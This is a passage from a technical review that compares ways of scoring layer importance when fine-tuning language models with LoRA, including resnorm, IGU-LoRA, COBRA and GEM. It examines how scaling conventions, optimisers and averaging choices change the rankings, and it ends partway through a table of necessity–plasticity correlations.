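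But changing the ranks changed the distribution. Sawant assigned ranks from 16 to 48 at random and found a correlation of 0.97 between a layer's rank and its share of the total gradient norm. Halving one layer's rank from 32 to 16 reduced its share from 3.93% to 2.85%. Sawant describes a feedback loop in which layers with higher rank receive more gradient and so appear more important.

Most of this effect probably follows from the algebra of LoRA. The gradient of B is sδ(Ax)ᵀ. Here s was constant, and the length of Ax grows roughly with the square root of the rank under the usual random initialisation, so halving the rank should reduce a share of 3.93% to about 2.8%, close to the measured value. Gradient magnitudes measured on adapters of unequal rank will therefore partly reflect the ranks. Sawant argues that the effect isn't just a matter of parameter counts, because it also appears among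 query matrices of identical size. But the adapters on those matrices still have different ranks, so this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

### Resnorm and the Layer Card

Curvature is the most general problem with raw gradients, since a sharply curved layer can have a large gradient and little to gain. Xu and colleagues correct for the part of the curvature that comes from the size of the activations. They treat an adapter as a linear function θ·φ of a layer's features φ, which tries to supply a missing correction r to the model's output. The loss is half the average of (θ·φ − r)². With the adapter at zero, the gradient g is minus the average of φr, and the curvature is Σ, the average of φφᵀ. Training the adapter to its best value therefore reduces the loss by

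½gᵀΣ⁻¹g.

The quantity gᵀΣ⁻¹g is the mean square of the part of r that the layer's features can reproduce. Xu and colleagues call its size the projected residual norm, or resnorm. Inverting Σ is expensive for a large model, so in practice they use

resnorm ≈ (average gradient norm) / √(average of ‖φ‖²).

In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 10, training helped equally in both cases, although the initial gradients had magnitudes of 1 and 10. Dividing each gradient by its input gives 1 for both.

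The practical formula removes differences in scale but not in shape, because it replaces the matrix Σ with one number. A single-token gradient norm is ‖δ‖ · ‖x‖, so dividing by the typical length of the input leaves roughly ‖δ‖, the length of the backward signal. In a Pre-LN model, this signal tends to weaken as the residual stream grows. Xu and colleagues found that resnorm fell steadily with depth in two GPT-2 models on three datasets, but at least part of that decline may be unrelated to the task.

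Xu and colleagues use a second quantity, activation energy, to judge how hard a layer is to train. It is the average squared size of the features, which equals the average eigenvalue of Σ. If some eigenvalues are very small, the adapter needs large weights to use the corresponding directions, and small errors in the gradient produce large errors in the solution. Low energy guarantees that at least one eigenvalue is small, but high energy doesn't rule it out. For example, eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 average about 50, yet they make training much harder than eigenvalues of 1 and 1. They therefore also looked at how the variation is spread over directions. In GPT-2, the layers with the highest resnorm, which had the most to gain, also had the most concentrated features, which made them the hardest to train.

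The third quantity is coupling, which is how much an update in one layer changes the benefit of an update in another. Suppose layers A and B each have gradient 1 and curvature 1, and a coupling of 0.8 makes their updates largely redundant. Layer C has gradient 0.5, curvature 1 and no coupling with A or B.

| Layers trained | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| A | 0.500 |
| B | 0.500 |
| C | 0.125 |
| A and B | 0.556 |
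| A and C | 0.625 |

Any method that scores layers individually would select A and B, but A and C are the better pair. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the joint benefit that gets weaker as coupling increases. If coupling fades with distance, spacing the adapters evenly guarantees a larger joint benefit than putting them side by side. The bound gives only a minimum, and coupling can also help. With a coupling of −0.8, training A and B together would reduce the loss by 5.

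The Layer Card records resnorm, activation energy, training cost and performance for the layers of one model, measured on reference tasks. For a new task, the engineer compares the task's resnorm ranking with those of the reference tasks and, if they are similar, reuses the placement that worked before. The performance entries require fine-tuning runs, so the figure of 1.35 seconds can't include the time for those runs.

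Xu and colleagues tested five-layer placements on Qwen3-8B. They used GSM8K, two other sets of mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Layers with adapters | GSM8K | HellaSwag | SVAMP | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with highest resnorm (early layers) | 75.8 | 79.4 | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Five with middle resnorm | 70.0 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
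| Five with lowest resnorm (late layers) | 61.3 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 50.4 |
| Five evenly spaced | 68.4 | 79.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| All | 70.4 | 89.3 | 59.3 | 55.7 |

On GSM8K and HellaSwag, raw gradient norms peaked in the middle of the network, where adapters scored 5.8 and 8.8 points lower than in the early layers. On GSM8K, the early layers had the smallest raw gradients. Resnorm identified the best region on these two tasks. On the other two, even spacing was slightly better, but the SVAMP scores are too close to distinguish the placements.

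High resnorm was a poor guide to which layers to adapt in GPT-2. With four adapted layers, random placement beat the highest-resnorm layers in five of six comparisons. Layers with middle resnorm did best in four, and evenly spaced layers did best in the other two. In Llama 2 7B, the best choice of five layers scored 8.8% on GSM8K, compared with 20.2% for adapting all layers. Dividing out the activation scale fixes a defect in the gradient norm, but the result still needs calibration on each model, so the Layer Card also records performance.

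### IGU-LoRA

Cui and colleagues try to fix saturation and the dependence on a single point by averaging gradients along a path. They keep AdaLoRA's division into slices but score each weight in p and q by

|w · (average of ∂L/∂w as the update grows from zero to its current size)|.

IGU-LoRA scores weights using integrated gradients, but it takes an absolute value that prevents the scores from adding up to the change in loss. It also divides the smoothed score by its fluctuations, whereas AdaLoRA multiplies the two. An erratic gradient therefore raises a weight's importance score in AdaLoRA but lowers it in IGU-LoRA.

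Computing the full average for every batch would be expensive, so IGU-LoRA picks one random intermediate point for each batch and combines its gradient, g(t), with those at the two ends:

(|w| / 2N) · |g(0) + 2g(t) + g(1)|, with N = 20.

This formula, as printed, gives the endpoints too much weight. Together they count for 5% of the full average, but here they count for half. Multiplying the sampled gradient by N − 1 would correct the proportions. If the code follows the printed formula, the score mixes a path average with the endpoint gradients that the method is meant to replace.

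Cui and colleagues tested variants on Qwen-2.5-0.5B:

| Method | BoolQ | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGU-LoRA, N = 20 | 82.45 | 34.16 | 58.31 |
| N = 10 | 82.14 | 33.95 | 58.05 |
| N = 4 | 82.02 | 33.83 | 57.93 |
| Multiplying by the fluctuations | 82.28 | 33.69 | 57.99 |
| Without the path coefficient | 81.87 | 33.76 | 57.82 |
| AdaLoRA | 80.32 | 33.27 | 56.80 |

Removing the path coefficient lowered the average score by 0.49 points. The version without it still beat AdaLoRA by 1.0 point, so about two-thirds of IGU-LoRA's advantage came from something other than the path. On GSM8K, the path added about five correct answers out of 1,319 test problems. The results are medians of five runs, without a measure of spread, and they are at most weak evidence that saturation matters much in practice. Training IGU-LoRA on BoolQ took 0.87 hours, compared with 0.73 for AdaLoRA and 0.42 for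 LoRA.

### COBRA

COBRA, a method presented at the ICML conference in 2026, keeps the raw gradient and combines it with a separate measure of what each layer contributes to the output. Ding, Zhao and colleagues, in *COBRA*, compute this contribution by moving the input in 50 steps from a baseline x₀ to a real example x. For layer l, with activations hⱼ and model output F, the score is

Aₗ(x) = Σⱼ [hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x₀)] × (average of ∂F/∂hⱼ along the path).

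They then calculate three quantities:

- Contribution, Φₗ, is the average of |Aₗ(x)| over 1,000 examples.
- The gradient score, Γₗ, is the square root of the average squared gradient norm of the layer's pretrained weights.
- The combined score, πₗ, is the product of the layer's shares of total Φ and total Γ, rescaled so that all layers sum to 1.

A layer with a higher πₗ starts with a higher probability of keeping each slice of its adapter. Training adjusts these probabilities, and COBRA keeps the most probable slices until it has used up the rank budget.

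Contribution and gradient had a correlation of 0.66 across the layers of RoBERTa-large and 0.56 across those of LLaMA-2-7B. Contribution peaked in the middle layers, around 13 to 16, while gradients peaked near the top, at layers 21 to 24. In both models, the last layer had one of the largest gradients but a small contribution. *COBRA* calls the two properties "decoupled" in its abstract, which is too strong, because both correlations are about three standard deviations above what random rankings would give for models with 24 and 32 layers.

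Gradients don't always peak in the top layers either. Xu and colleagues found that raw gradients in LLaMA-2-7B peaked in the early layers on HellaSwag. They measured the gradients of adapters, while COBRA uses the gradients of the pretrained matrices, so two papers can report opposite gradient profiles for the same model.

In DeBERTaV3-base, using only contribution or only gradients gave an accuracy of 88.8, adding the two gave 89.2, and multiplying them gave 89.9. Ordinary LoRA with equal ranks scored 88.7 on GLUE with the same model. So neither score alone was much better than ignoring layer importance, and nearly all the improvement came from combining them. Ding and colleagues report a single figure for both one-factor versions and no spread across runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the 1.1-point gain from multiplying the scores is.

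COBRA's interpretation of its contribution score has a mathematical problem. The paper states that the scores of all the layers add up to F(x) − F(x₀), so that each layer receives a separate part of the output. Standard conductance, the measure that COBRA adapts, multiplies ∂F/∂hⱼ by the rate at which hⱼ changes at each point on the path, then averages the products. By the chain rule, the total for each complete hidden layer is already F(x) − F(x₀), since everything that reaches the output passes through that layer. In a 24-layer model, the scores would add up to 24 times the output difference, and every layer would have the same score.

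COBRA's formula avoids the tie by multiplying two averages instead of averaging the products. In a network with two hidden layers that each square their input, h₁ = x², h₂ = h₁² and F = h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conductance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| COBRA's formula | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |

Neither sum equals 1. The two formulas differ by the covariance, along the path, between a layer's gradient and the rate at which its activations change. If the gradient or the rate is constant along the path, the formulas agree and the layer scores exactly F(x) − F(x₀). The differences between layers in COBRA's score therefore reflect how non-linear the network is along the path before and after each layer. The score might still help in choosing ranks, as the experiments suggest, but it doesn't measure each layer's share of the output.

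A transformer's residual stream does let a researcher divide F(x) − F(x₀) exactly among the token vector and the blocks. The final stream is the sum of the token vector and the outputs of all the blocks, so the researcher can multiply the gradient at the final stream by the rate at which each of these terms changes, and average along the path. However, this credits each block only with its direct effect on the final stream, and a block in the middle of the network may matter mainly because of what it changes in the blocks above it.

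## How scaling conventions change the readings

An engineer can rescale a network's weights in ways that leave all its predictions the same. Gradient norms and activation norms can change a great deal when this happens, so they partly reflect an arbitrary choice of units. The simplest example has two layers with one weight each:

y = w₂w₁x.

The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give y = x for every input. Let D be the derivative of the loss with respect to y, which is also the same for both pairs of weights. By the chain rule,

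∂L/∂w₁ = D·w₂x and ∂L/∂w₂ = D·w₁x,

so each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. With x and D both equal to 1, the readings are:

| Reading | Layer 1, weights (1, 1) | Layer 2, weights (1, 1) | Layer 1, weights (10, 0.1) | Layer 2, weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Gradient divided by weight | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Activation after the layer | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
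| Weight times gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output if the layer's weight is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling changes the ratio of the two gradients from 1:1 to 1:100. Dividing each gradient by its layer's weight makes the ratio 1:10,000, because the layer with the larger gradient also has the smaller weight. The activation between the layers, w₁x, grows tenfold because w₁ does.

Weight times gradient is w₁·Dw₂x for layer 1 and w₂·Dw₁x for layer 2. Both equal Dy, which depends only on the function the network computes. Setting either weight to zero gives an output of zero at either scale, so the ablation scores stay the same. Shapley values also stay the same, because they depend only on how well the network performs with neither layer, one layer or both layers active.

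This holds if "absent" means the weight is zero. Replacing layer 1 with a direct connection would instead give y = w₂x, which is x at one scale and 0.1x at the other. Bypassing a whole transformer block avoids this problem if the rescaling happens inside the block, because the rescaling then leaves the block's output unchanged.

Update size also depends on the scale, but in the opposite direction to the gradient. Suppose the new task requires y = 1.2x, and the engineer trains one weight while freezing the other. Starting from (1, 1), either weight must move by 0.2. Starting from (10, 0.1), w₁ must move by 2 but w₂ by only 0.02. The update is 20% of the starting weight in every case, which is a reason to divide ‖ΔW‖ by ‖W‖ when comparing layers.

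The unequal gradients show which layer learns faster at first. With weights (10, 0.1), a small step of plain gradient descent changes y 10,000 times as much through layer 2 as through layer 1. But either weight, trained alone for long enough, can produce any multiple of x, so the gradients don't show which layer could learn the task.

### Rescaling inside a transformer

Real transformers allow the same kind of rescaling. In the attention sub-layer, the value matrix produces vectors that the model averages over tokens and then multiplies by the output matrix. There is no non-linear function between the two matrices, so multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c changes nothing. The squared gradient norm of the two matrices together becomes

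‖∇V‖²/c² + c²‖∇O‖²,

where ∇V and ∇O are their gradients before the rescaling. If ∇O isn't zero, a large enough c makes this sum as large as one likes. Someone could therefore move any such layer to the top of a gradient ranking without altering a single prediction.

Trained models are unlikely to be as unbalanced as this. Weight decay penalises the sum w₁² + w₂², which for a fixed product w₂w₁ is smallest when the two weights are equal in size. But weight decay acts slowly, and the layers of a pretrained model may not all have reached the same balance.

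Normalisation creates another dependence on scale. Suppose a normalisation step directly follows a weight matrix W. Multiplying W by a positive constant c then has no effect on the loss, so L(cW) = L(W). Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

c · ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W), and so ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W)/c.

When a weight matrix's output is normalised, multiplying the matrix by 10 divides its gradient by 10. Normalisation removes the output vector's length and keeps only its direction. The larger matrix produces a vector ten times as long, so the same small change to the matrix's entries turns that vector by only a tenth of the angle and has a tenth of the effect.

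Differentiating L(cW) = L(W) with respect to c and setting c to 1 gives W · ∇L(W) = 0. The signed sum of weight times gradient over the whole matrix is therefore zero, even if setting the matrix to zero would ruin the model. Methods that take absolute values before adding avoid this. The product of the two norms, ‖W‖ · ‖∇L‖, also avoids it and doesn't depend on c.

The condition holds for the query and key matrices in models that normalise each query and key vector. It doesn't hold for a single matrix that writes to the residual stream of a Pre-LN model, because its output joins the rest of the stream before the next normalisation. But multiplying the token vectors and the output of every block by the same c makes every residual-stream norm c times as large and leaves a Pre-LN model's predictions unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that normalisation uses to avoid dividing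 by zero. Activation norms are therefore much harder to compare between two models than between two layers of one model, where this rescaling preserves the order of the layers.

### LoRA's scaling factor

Engineers usually set LoRA's scaling factor s to α/r, where r is the rank. In 2023 Kalajdzievski proposed α/√r, in a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA or rsLoRA, because the usual factor becomes too small at high ranks. The choice affects gradient readings from the start of training. For one token, B's initial gradient has norm s · ‖δ‖ · ‖Ax‖, and with the usual random starting values ‖Ax‖ grows roughly with √r. For two layers that are otherwise alike, one with rank 8 and the other with rank 64, setting α to 16 gives:

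| Rule for s | s at rank 8 | s at rank 64 | Ratio of B's initial gradient norms, rank 8 to rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 1 : 2.83 |
| α/r | 2 | 0.25 | 2.83 : 1 |
| α/√r | 5.66 | 2 | 1 : 1 |

The scaling convention can therefore reverse the order of two layers or make them tie. Sawant's feedback loop, in which layers with higher rank receive more gradient, appeared in an experiment with constant s. Under α/r, the initial bias would favour layers with lower rank, so a method that gives more rank to layers with large gradients would tend to undo its earlier allocations.

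The reason for the square root comes from the first training step. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the step changes B from zero to −ηsδ(Ax)ᵀ. For the same token, the adapter's output is then

sBAx = −ηs²‖Ax‖²δ,

which grows with s²r. Under α/r this is proportional to 1/r, so the rank-64 adapter has an eighth of the effect of the rank-8 adapter. Under α/√r the effect is independent of rank.

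The result is different with Adam, whose first step moves every entry of B with a nonzero gradient by about η. The adapter's output therefore grows with s·r, which is independent of rank when s = α/r but 2.83 times as large at rank 64 as at rank 8 when s = α/√r. Neither scaling rule makes the ranks equivalent for both optimisers, at least at the first step. The simplest precaution is to give every layer the same rank while measuring importance and change the ranks afterwards.

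The matrices A and B also need separate treatment. A's gradient starts at zero because B does. After one step, B is proportional to the learning rate, and so is A's gradient. Early in training, the size of A's gradient therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps taken, as well as on the layer. *LAARA* (2026), which describes a way of setting ranks from LoRA gradients, plots the gradient norms of A and B separately for each layer and normalises the scores separately for each type of matrix.

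The norms of A and B mean little on their own, because multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the adapter unchanged. The same change makes B's gradient ten times smaller and A's ten times larger. After a short training run, ‖A‖ may mostly reflect its random starting values. The norm of the full update, ‖sBA‖, avoids these problems, as long as the calculation includes s. The product ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ can be misleading, since it is only an upper limit on ‖BA‖. For a single slice of an adapter, the product of the norms equals the norm of the slice, so Suri and colleagues' slice score is sound in this respect.

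### Matrix size and shape

Larger matrices tend to have larger Frobenius norms. If every entry of a gradient is 0.001, a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix has a norm of 2.0, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a norm of 4.1, and a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix has a norm of 7.7. The average per parameter is 0.001 for all three. Choosing between the norm and the average rarely affects a comparison of whole blocks in an ordinary transformer, because every block has matrices of the same shapes. The choice matters when a method scores single matrices or when a model contains different kinds of blocks.

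How a researcher combines matrices into a layer score can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the two matrices in layer A have gradient norms of 3 and 4, and those in layer B have norms of 6 and 0.5. Adding the norms gives 7 for A and 6.5 for B, but taking the Frobenius norm of all the entries together gives 5 for A and 6.02 for B.

*IFCLoRA* (2026), which describes another method for choosing ranks, notes that gradient magnitudes differ systematically between the query, key, value and output matrices. The method therefore normalises gradient scores within each matrix type before comparing them. This removes differences that come from a matrix's type, but it also removes any real difference in how much the types matter to the task.

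Two gradients with the same Frobenius norm can also require adapters of very different ranks. If a gradient has a single nonzero singular value of 1, a rank-1 adapter can reproduce it completely. If it has 100 singular values of 0.1, its Frobenius norm is still 1, but a rank-8 adapter can reproduce only 8% of its squared norm. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) makes this argument for separating importance from rank. Its allocation method measures importance by weight times gradient, as GoRA does, and uses a separate score for how many directions the gradient spreads across.

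### Averaging over examples and tokens

Because averaging gradients before taking the norm cancels disagreements between examples, the number of examples in each average can affect the ranking. Suppose each example's gradient has a part that is common to all examples, of length μ, and a random part of typical length σ. The average gradient of n examples has a typical norm of

√(μ² + σ²/n).

If layer A has μ = 1 and σ = 10, and layer B has μ = 2 and σ = 5, the single-example norms are about 10.0 and 5.4, and layer A ranks first. For averages of 1,000 examples, the norms are 1.05 and 2.01, and layer B ranks first. The order switches at 25 examples. Two researchers who both report "the gradient norm of a batch" could rank these layers in opposite orders if one used batches of 16 and the other batches of 64.

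In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) reports an extreme case of gradients cancelling in BERT-base. The comparison is between sentence prediction, which trains the model to predict whether one sentence follows another, and Barlow Twins, which trains it to give similar representations to two versions of the same input. Single-example gradients were about 60 times larger for Barlow Twins, but they cancelled almost completely when averaged, whereas the sentence-prediction gradients mostly pointed in the same direction. This comparison is between objectives rather than layers, but gradients from different layers could differ in the same way.

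Researchers who average single-example norms still have to choose the type of average. If a layer's gradient has norm 1 on nine examples and 20 on the tenth, the mean is 2.9 and the root mean square is 6.4. A layer with norm 4 on every example scores 4 by both, so it ranks above the first layer by the mean but below it by the root mean square.

The loss can be a sum or a mean over the tokens in a text. If every text has the same length, switching from one to the other multiplies all gradients by the same number and doesn't affect the ranking of layers. If lengths differ, a summed loss gives more weight to the long texts. Suppose a sample has one text of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. With the mean loss, layer A has gradient norms of 5 and 1 on these texts, and layer B has norms of 2 and 2, so A has the higher average. With the summed loss, A's norms become 50 and 1,000 and B's become 20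 and 2,000, so B has the higher average.

Scores computed for each token must also be combined within each example. *IFCLoRA* takes the largest token score in each example and then averages over examples. Taking the largest keeps a strong effect at one token from being averaged out by hundreds of weak ones, but it makes the result sensitive to unusual tokens. Each token's score is the gradient with respect to a matrix's output, multiplied by the output itself, so it is protected against rescaling in the same way as weight times gradient. But the gradient comes from the loss of the whole example, so the score still depends on whether that loss is a sum or a mean.

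### Raw gradients and Adam updates

A raw gradient norm describes the steepness of the loss, and most fine-tuning uses an optimiser that discards much of this information. Adam keeps two moving averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and changes the weight by about

−η · m/√v.

Under Adam, a constant gradient of any size moves its weight by the learning rate η at each step. A gradient that alternates between +10 and −10 moves its weight by only about a twentieth of η, with the usual decay rate for m, the running average of gradients. The size of a layer's Adam update therefore depends much more on how consistent its gradients are and how many parameters it has than on how large the gradients are. AdamW, the version that most of these studies use, also shrinks each weight slightly at every step, which adds a term proportional to the weight to the update.

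Using Adam updates instead of gradients reduces the dependence on scale but does not remove it. With weights (10, 0.1) in the example at the start of this section, Adam's first step moves both weights by η. The change in w₁ shifts y by 0.1η and the change in w₂ shifts it by 10η, so the ratio is 1:100, compared with 1:10,000 under plain gradient descent.

### Equalising the size of updates

Several studies have found that fine-tuning changes a model's later layers more than its early ones. This might show that tasks depend on later layers, or only that later layers receive larger updates. To distinguish these explanations, Billa ran 240 fine-tuning experiments on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and in some experiments made the updates the same relative size in every layer.

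Billa measured how much activations changed at seven depths in each model, using 290 test inputs. At each depth, Billa centred the activations from before and after fine-tuning, scaled them to the same overall size, and rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible. The remaining difference, called the Procrustes distance, runs from 0 to √2. Because of the scaling step, growth in the length of the residual stream doesn't count as change. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means that change increases towards the output, and the slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs without the equal-step control.

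For the control, Billa adjusted each layer after every AdamW step so that

‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ = 0.001,

keeping the direction of the update but fixing its relative size. The control covered five small models, with four training objectives each. BERT-base, OPT-125m and GPT-2 medium have sequential blocks, in which the feed-forward network works on the result of attention. Pythia-160m and CodeGen-350M have parallel blocks, in which attention and the feed-forward network read the same vector and the block adds their outputs.

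By Billa's count, the tilt towards late layers survived in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective with sequential blocks, and in 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. The results for the OPT and Pythia models show how much depended on the objective and the size of the model:

| Model | Objective | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m (sequential) | Next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
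| | Masked spans | 0.187 | 0.385 |
| | SimCSE | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| | Barlow Twins | 0.304 | 0.348 |
| Pythia-160m (parallel) | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| | Masked spans | 0.179 | 0.018 |
| | SimCSE | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| | Barlow Twins | 0.283 | −0.236 |
| OPT-1.3B (sequential) | Next token | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B (parallel) | Next token | 0.174 | 0.265 |

SimCSE trains a model to place two versions of the same text close together and different texts far apart. Billa groups it with Barlow Twins as a contrastive objective. In the four models that predict text from left to right, the tilt persisted in only two of the eight combinations of model and contrastive objective. It persisted in seven of the eight combinations that involved predicting the next token or masked spans, but those seven include Pythia-160m's slope of 0.018, which is classed as a collapse in the 2-of-8 count for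 parallel blocks.

The difference between the two kinds of block did not persist in larger models. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, the tilt remained in both models tested and was steeper in Pythia, which has parallel blocks. With only two models at this size and one objective, the experiment can't show whether the reversal comes from size or from other differences between the models. Billa concludes that the late tilt has several causes, whose strength varies with architecture, objective and scale.

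Changes in the residual stream carry over to higher layers, so activations near the output can accumulate changes from the whole network. We might therefore expect a positive slope under equal steps even if every layer contributed the same amount. The slope shows that larger relative updates in late layers aren't needed to produce it, but not that late layers learn more of the task.

The amount of change can also vary greatly with depth even when the slope is zero. When Pythia-160m trained on next-token prediction with equal steps, the distance was 0.37 near the input, 0.96 at 40% of the depth and 0.48 at the output. The middle of the network changed most, and a straight line fitted to this kind of peak can be flat. Equal steps also made the total change much larger. At 40% of the depth, the distance was only 0.09 after standard training, so the two runs differ in how far the model moved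 as well as in how the updates were distributed.

The two conditions also differed in other ways. The standard runs in the table used a learning rate that fell by 5% with each layer down from the top, which gives the bottom layer of a 12-layer model about 57% of the top layer's rate. This decrease can't be the main cause of the late tilt, because runs with a uniform rate had the tilt too. BERT-base also trained for three passes through the data in the standard runs but one in the equal-step runs.

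The control removes differences in ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, which also depend on the size of the pretrained weights and the consistency of the gradients. It does not isolate raw gradient size, because AdamW has already removed most of that from the updates. When a layer's gradients are close to zero, forcing a full-sized step can amplify noise, and Billa suggests this is why the tilt collapsed for contrastive objectives. Billa also acknowledges that steps of equal relative size can affect the model's behavior unequally, and that a control weighted by Fisher information would address this but require more computation.

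### Choosing parameters by gradient-to-weight ratio

Some methods use relative change to decide what to train. Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *GEM*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, fine-tune only a small fraction of a model's existing weights, such as 0.1%, and choose those with the highest gradient-to-weight ratio:

ρ = |∂L/∂w| / |w|.

Kang and colleagues start from plain gradient descent, which changes a weight by η times its gradient. As a proportion of the weight, this change is ηρ, where ρ is the gradient divided by the weight. If two weights have the same gradient, the smaller one changes by a larger proportion, which they argue is likely to change the model's behaviour more. They call ρ "scale-invariant".

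In the two-layer example, the gradient-to-weight ratio depends on scale more than any other reading, going from 1:1 to 1:10,000 while the function stays the same. Choosing units that make a weight c times larger makes its gradient c times smaller, so the ratio falls by a factor of c². Relative change does matter, but the product of weight and gradient, rather than their ratio, measures its effect on the loss. Increasing w by 1% changes the loss by about 0.01 × w · ∂L/∂w, which doesn't depend on the units.

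The ratio also tends to be higher for weights close to zero. A weight of 0.0001 with a gradient of 0.001 has a ratio of 10, while a weight of 1 with a gradient of 1 has a ratio of 1. But a small step of plain gradient descent on the larger weight would reduce the loss a million times as much.

Kang and colleagues also give a mathematical justification. A gradient step reduces the loss by about η‖∇L‖². They divide this by ‖∇L‖ and then by ‖w‖ to get the relative size of the update, η‖∇L‖/‖w‖. The algebra is correct, but the predicted reduction in loss doesn't depend on ‖w‖, which appears in the result only because they divided by it.

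The ratio could still work as a practical rule. A pretrained model has one particular set of weights, and changing the small ones might do less damage to its existing abilities. Kang and colleagues tested four selection rules on OPT-125M, training it to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Choosing by ratio produced the largest relative change in the weights and the largest estimated reduction in loss. The first result is close to what the rule selects for. For the second, they multiplied the initial gradient by the total weight change, so the estimate may differ from the actual reduction after ten passes through the data.

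To divide the budget among layers, GEM multiplies the norm of each layer's ratios by their entropy, which is high when the ratios are spread evenly over many weights and low when a few weights dominate. In OPT-1.3B, with 0.1% of the parameters trained, validation accuracy was:

| How the budget was divided | SST-2 | BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 91.7 | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| By the norm of the ratios | 93.1 | 69.9 | 66.6 |
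| By norm times entropy | 94.8 | 72.4 | 70.3 |

Dividing the budget among layers by norm improved results by about 1.5 points, and including entropy added another 1.7 to 3.8. All three cases used the ratio to choose weights within each layer, so these results support unequal budgets more directly than they support the ratio itself. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by c, and compensating elsewhere, would leave the entropy unchanged but divide the norm of the ratios by c², so the layer's budget still depends on scale.

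### Where gradients peak

In COBRA, Ding and colleagues found the largest gradients in the top layers. Abbes and colleagues found that LoRA updates in transformers were largest in the late layers, and that gradient rankings had an average Spearman correlation of −0.66 with update size. This suggests that their gradients, unlike those in COBRA, were generally larger in the early layers.

The type of average doesn't seem to explain the conflict. COBRA uses the root mean square of single-example gradient norms and Abbes and colleagues use their mean, but Abbes and colleagues also computed a Fisher score, the average squared gradient norm. This score is the square of COBRA's formula, so it ranks layers in the same order, and it also conflicted with update size in the transformers where they tested it. Large weights in late layers don't explain it either, because dividing each update by the size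 of the pretrained weights left the main pattern unchanged.

Architecture could explain part of the difference. One of COBRA's two published profiles comes from RoBERTa-large, a Post-LN model, and Xiong and colleagues showed that Post-LN models have large gradients near the output at the start of pretraining. In the Pre-LN models that Abbes and colleagues tested, the residual stream's growth tends to weaken the backward signal in later layers. But COBRA's other profile comes from LLaMA-2-7B, which is also a Pre-LN model.

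The two findings for LLaMA-2-7B may be compatible, because a peak in one layer has a limited effect on a rank correlation across all layers. Suppose a 32-layer model has updates that grow steadily with depth and gradients that shrink steadily, except that the last layer has the largest gradient of all. The correlation between the two rankings is still −0.82. The high gradient that COBRA singles out in layer 32 therefore doesn't contradict a strongly negative correlation over the whole network. A wider peak is harder to reconcile with such a correlation. If the top four layers of a 24-layer model had the largest gradients and the rest declined with depth, the correlation would be only about −0.16.

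The task and the choice of matrices may also contribute, and they may help explain why COBRA's profile of LLaMA-2-7B differs from the one Xu and colleagues found. Billa found that left-to-right models trained with contrastive objectives had almost no gradient in their early layers, so the training objective alone can move the peak. A classification task that adds a new, untrained output layer might have a similar effect. If Abbes and colleagues measured gradients for different weights than COBRA did, systematic differences between types of matrix could shift the profile further.

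Ding and colleagues report that gradient magnitude varies by a factor of 9 to 18 across the layers of the models they examined, while Abbes and colleagues describe their gradient profiles as nearly flat. None of the explanations above clearly accounts for this difference. Finding the cause would require measuring the same model on the same task and changing one convention at a time. In a nearly flat profile, the ranking of layers depends on small differences, so a change of convention could easily reorder them.

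## How the measures compare on the same models

Most of the studies described so far test one or two measures on their own choice of models and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Abbes and colleagues applied seven measures to the same checkpoints: activation norm, gradient norm, resnorm, ShapLoRA, layer ablation, the size of LoRA updates, and TELL-TALE, a method that chooses which layers to remove for a given task. They tested ten transformers from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and four Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion. Mamba is a state-space model, in which each block updates a running summary of the text at every token instead of using attention.

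The ten tasks cover code (HumanEval and MBPP), mathematics (GSM8K), questions about passages and long documents (SQuAD and LongBench), and multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense (MMLU, GPQA, ARC, PIQA and WinoGrande). For each model and task, Abbes and colleagues bypassed the layers one at a time to measure necessity, then trained LoRA adapters and took the norm of each layer's update as its plasticity. They averaged the Spearman correlation between the two layer rankings over the tasks and called the result necessity–plasticity alignment.

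### Necessity against plasticity

| Model | Layers | Alignment | Without the first layer | With full fine-tuning | First layer's share of ablation damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 89% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 | 60% |
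| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | +0.10 | not run | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 | 54% |
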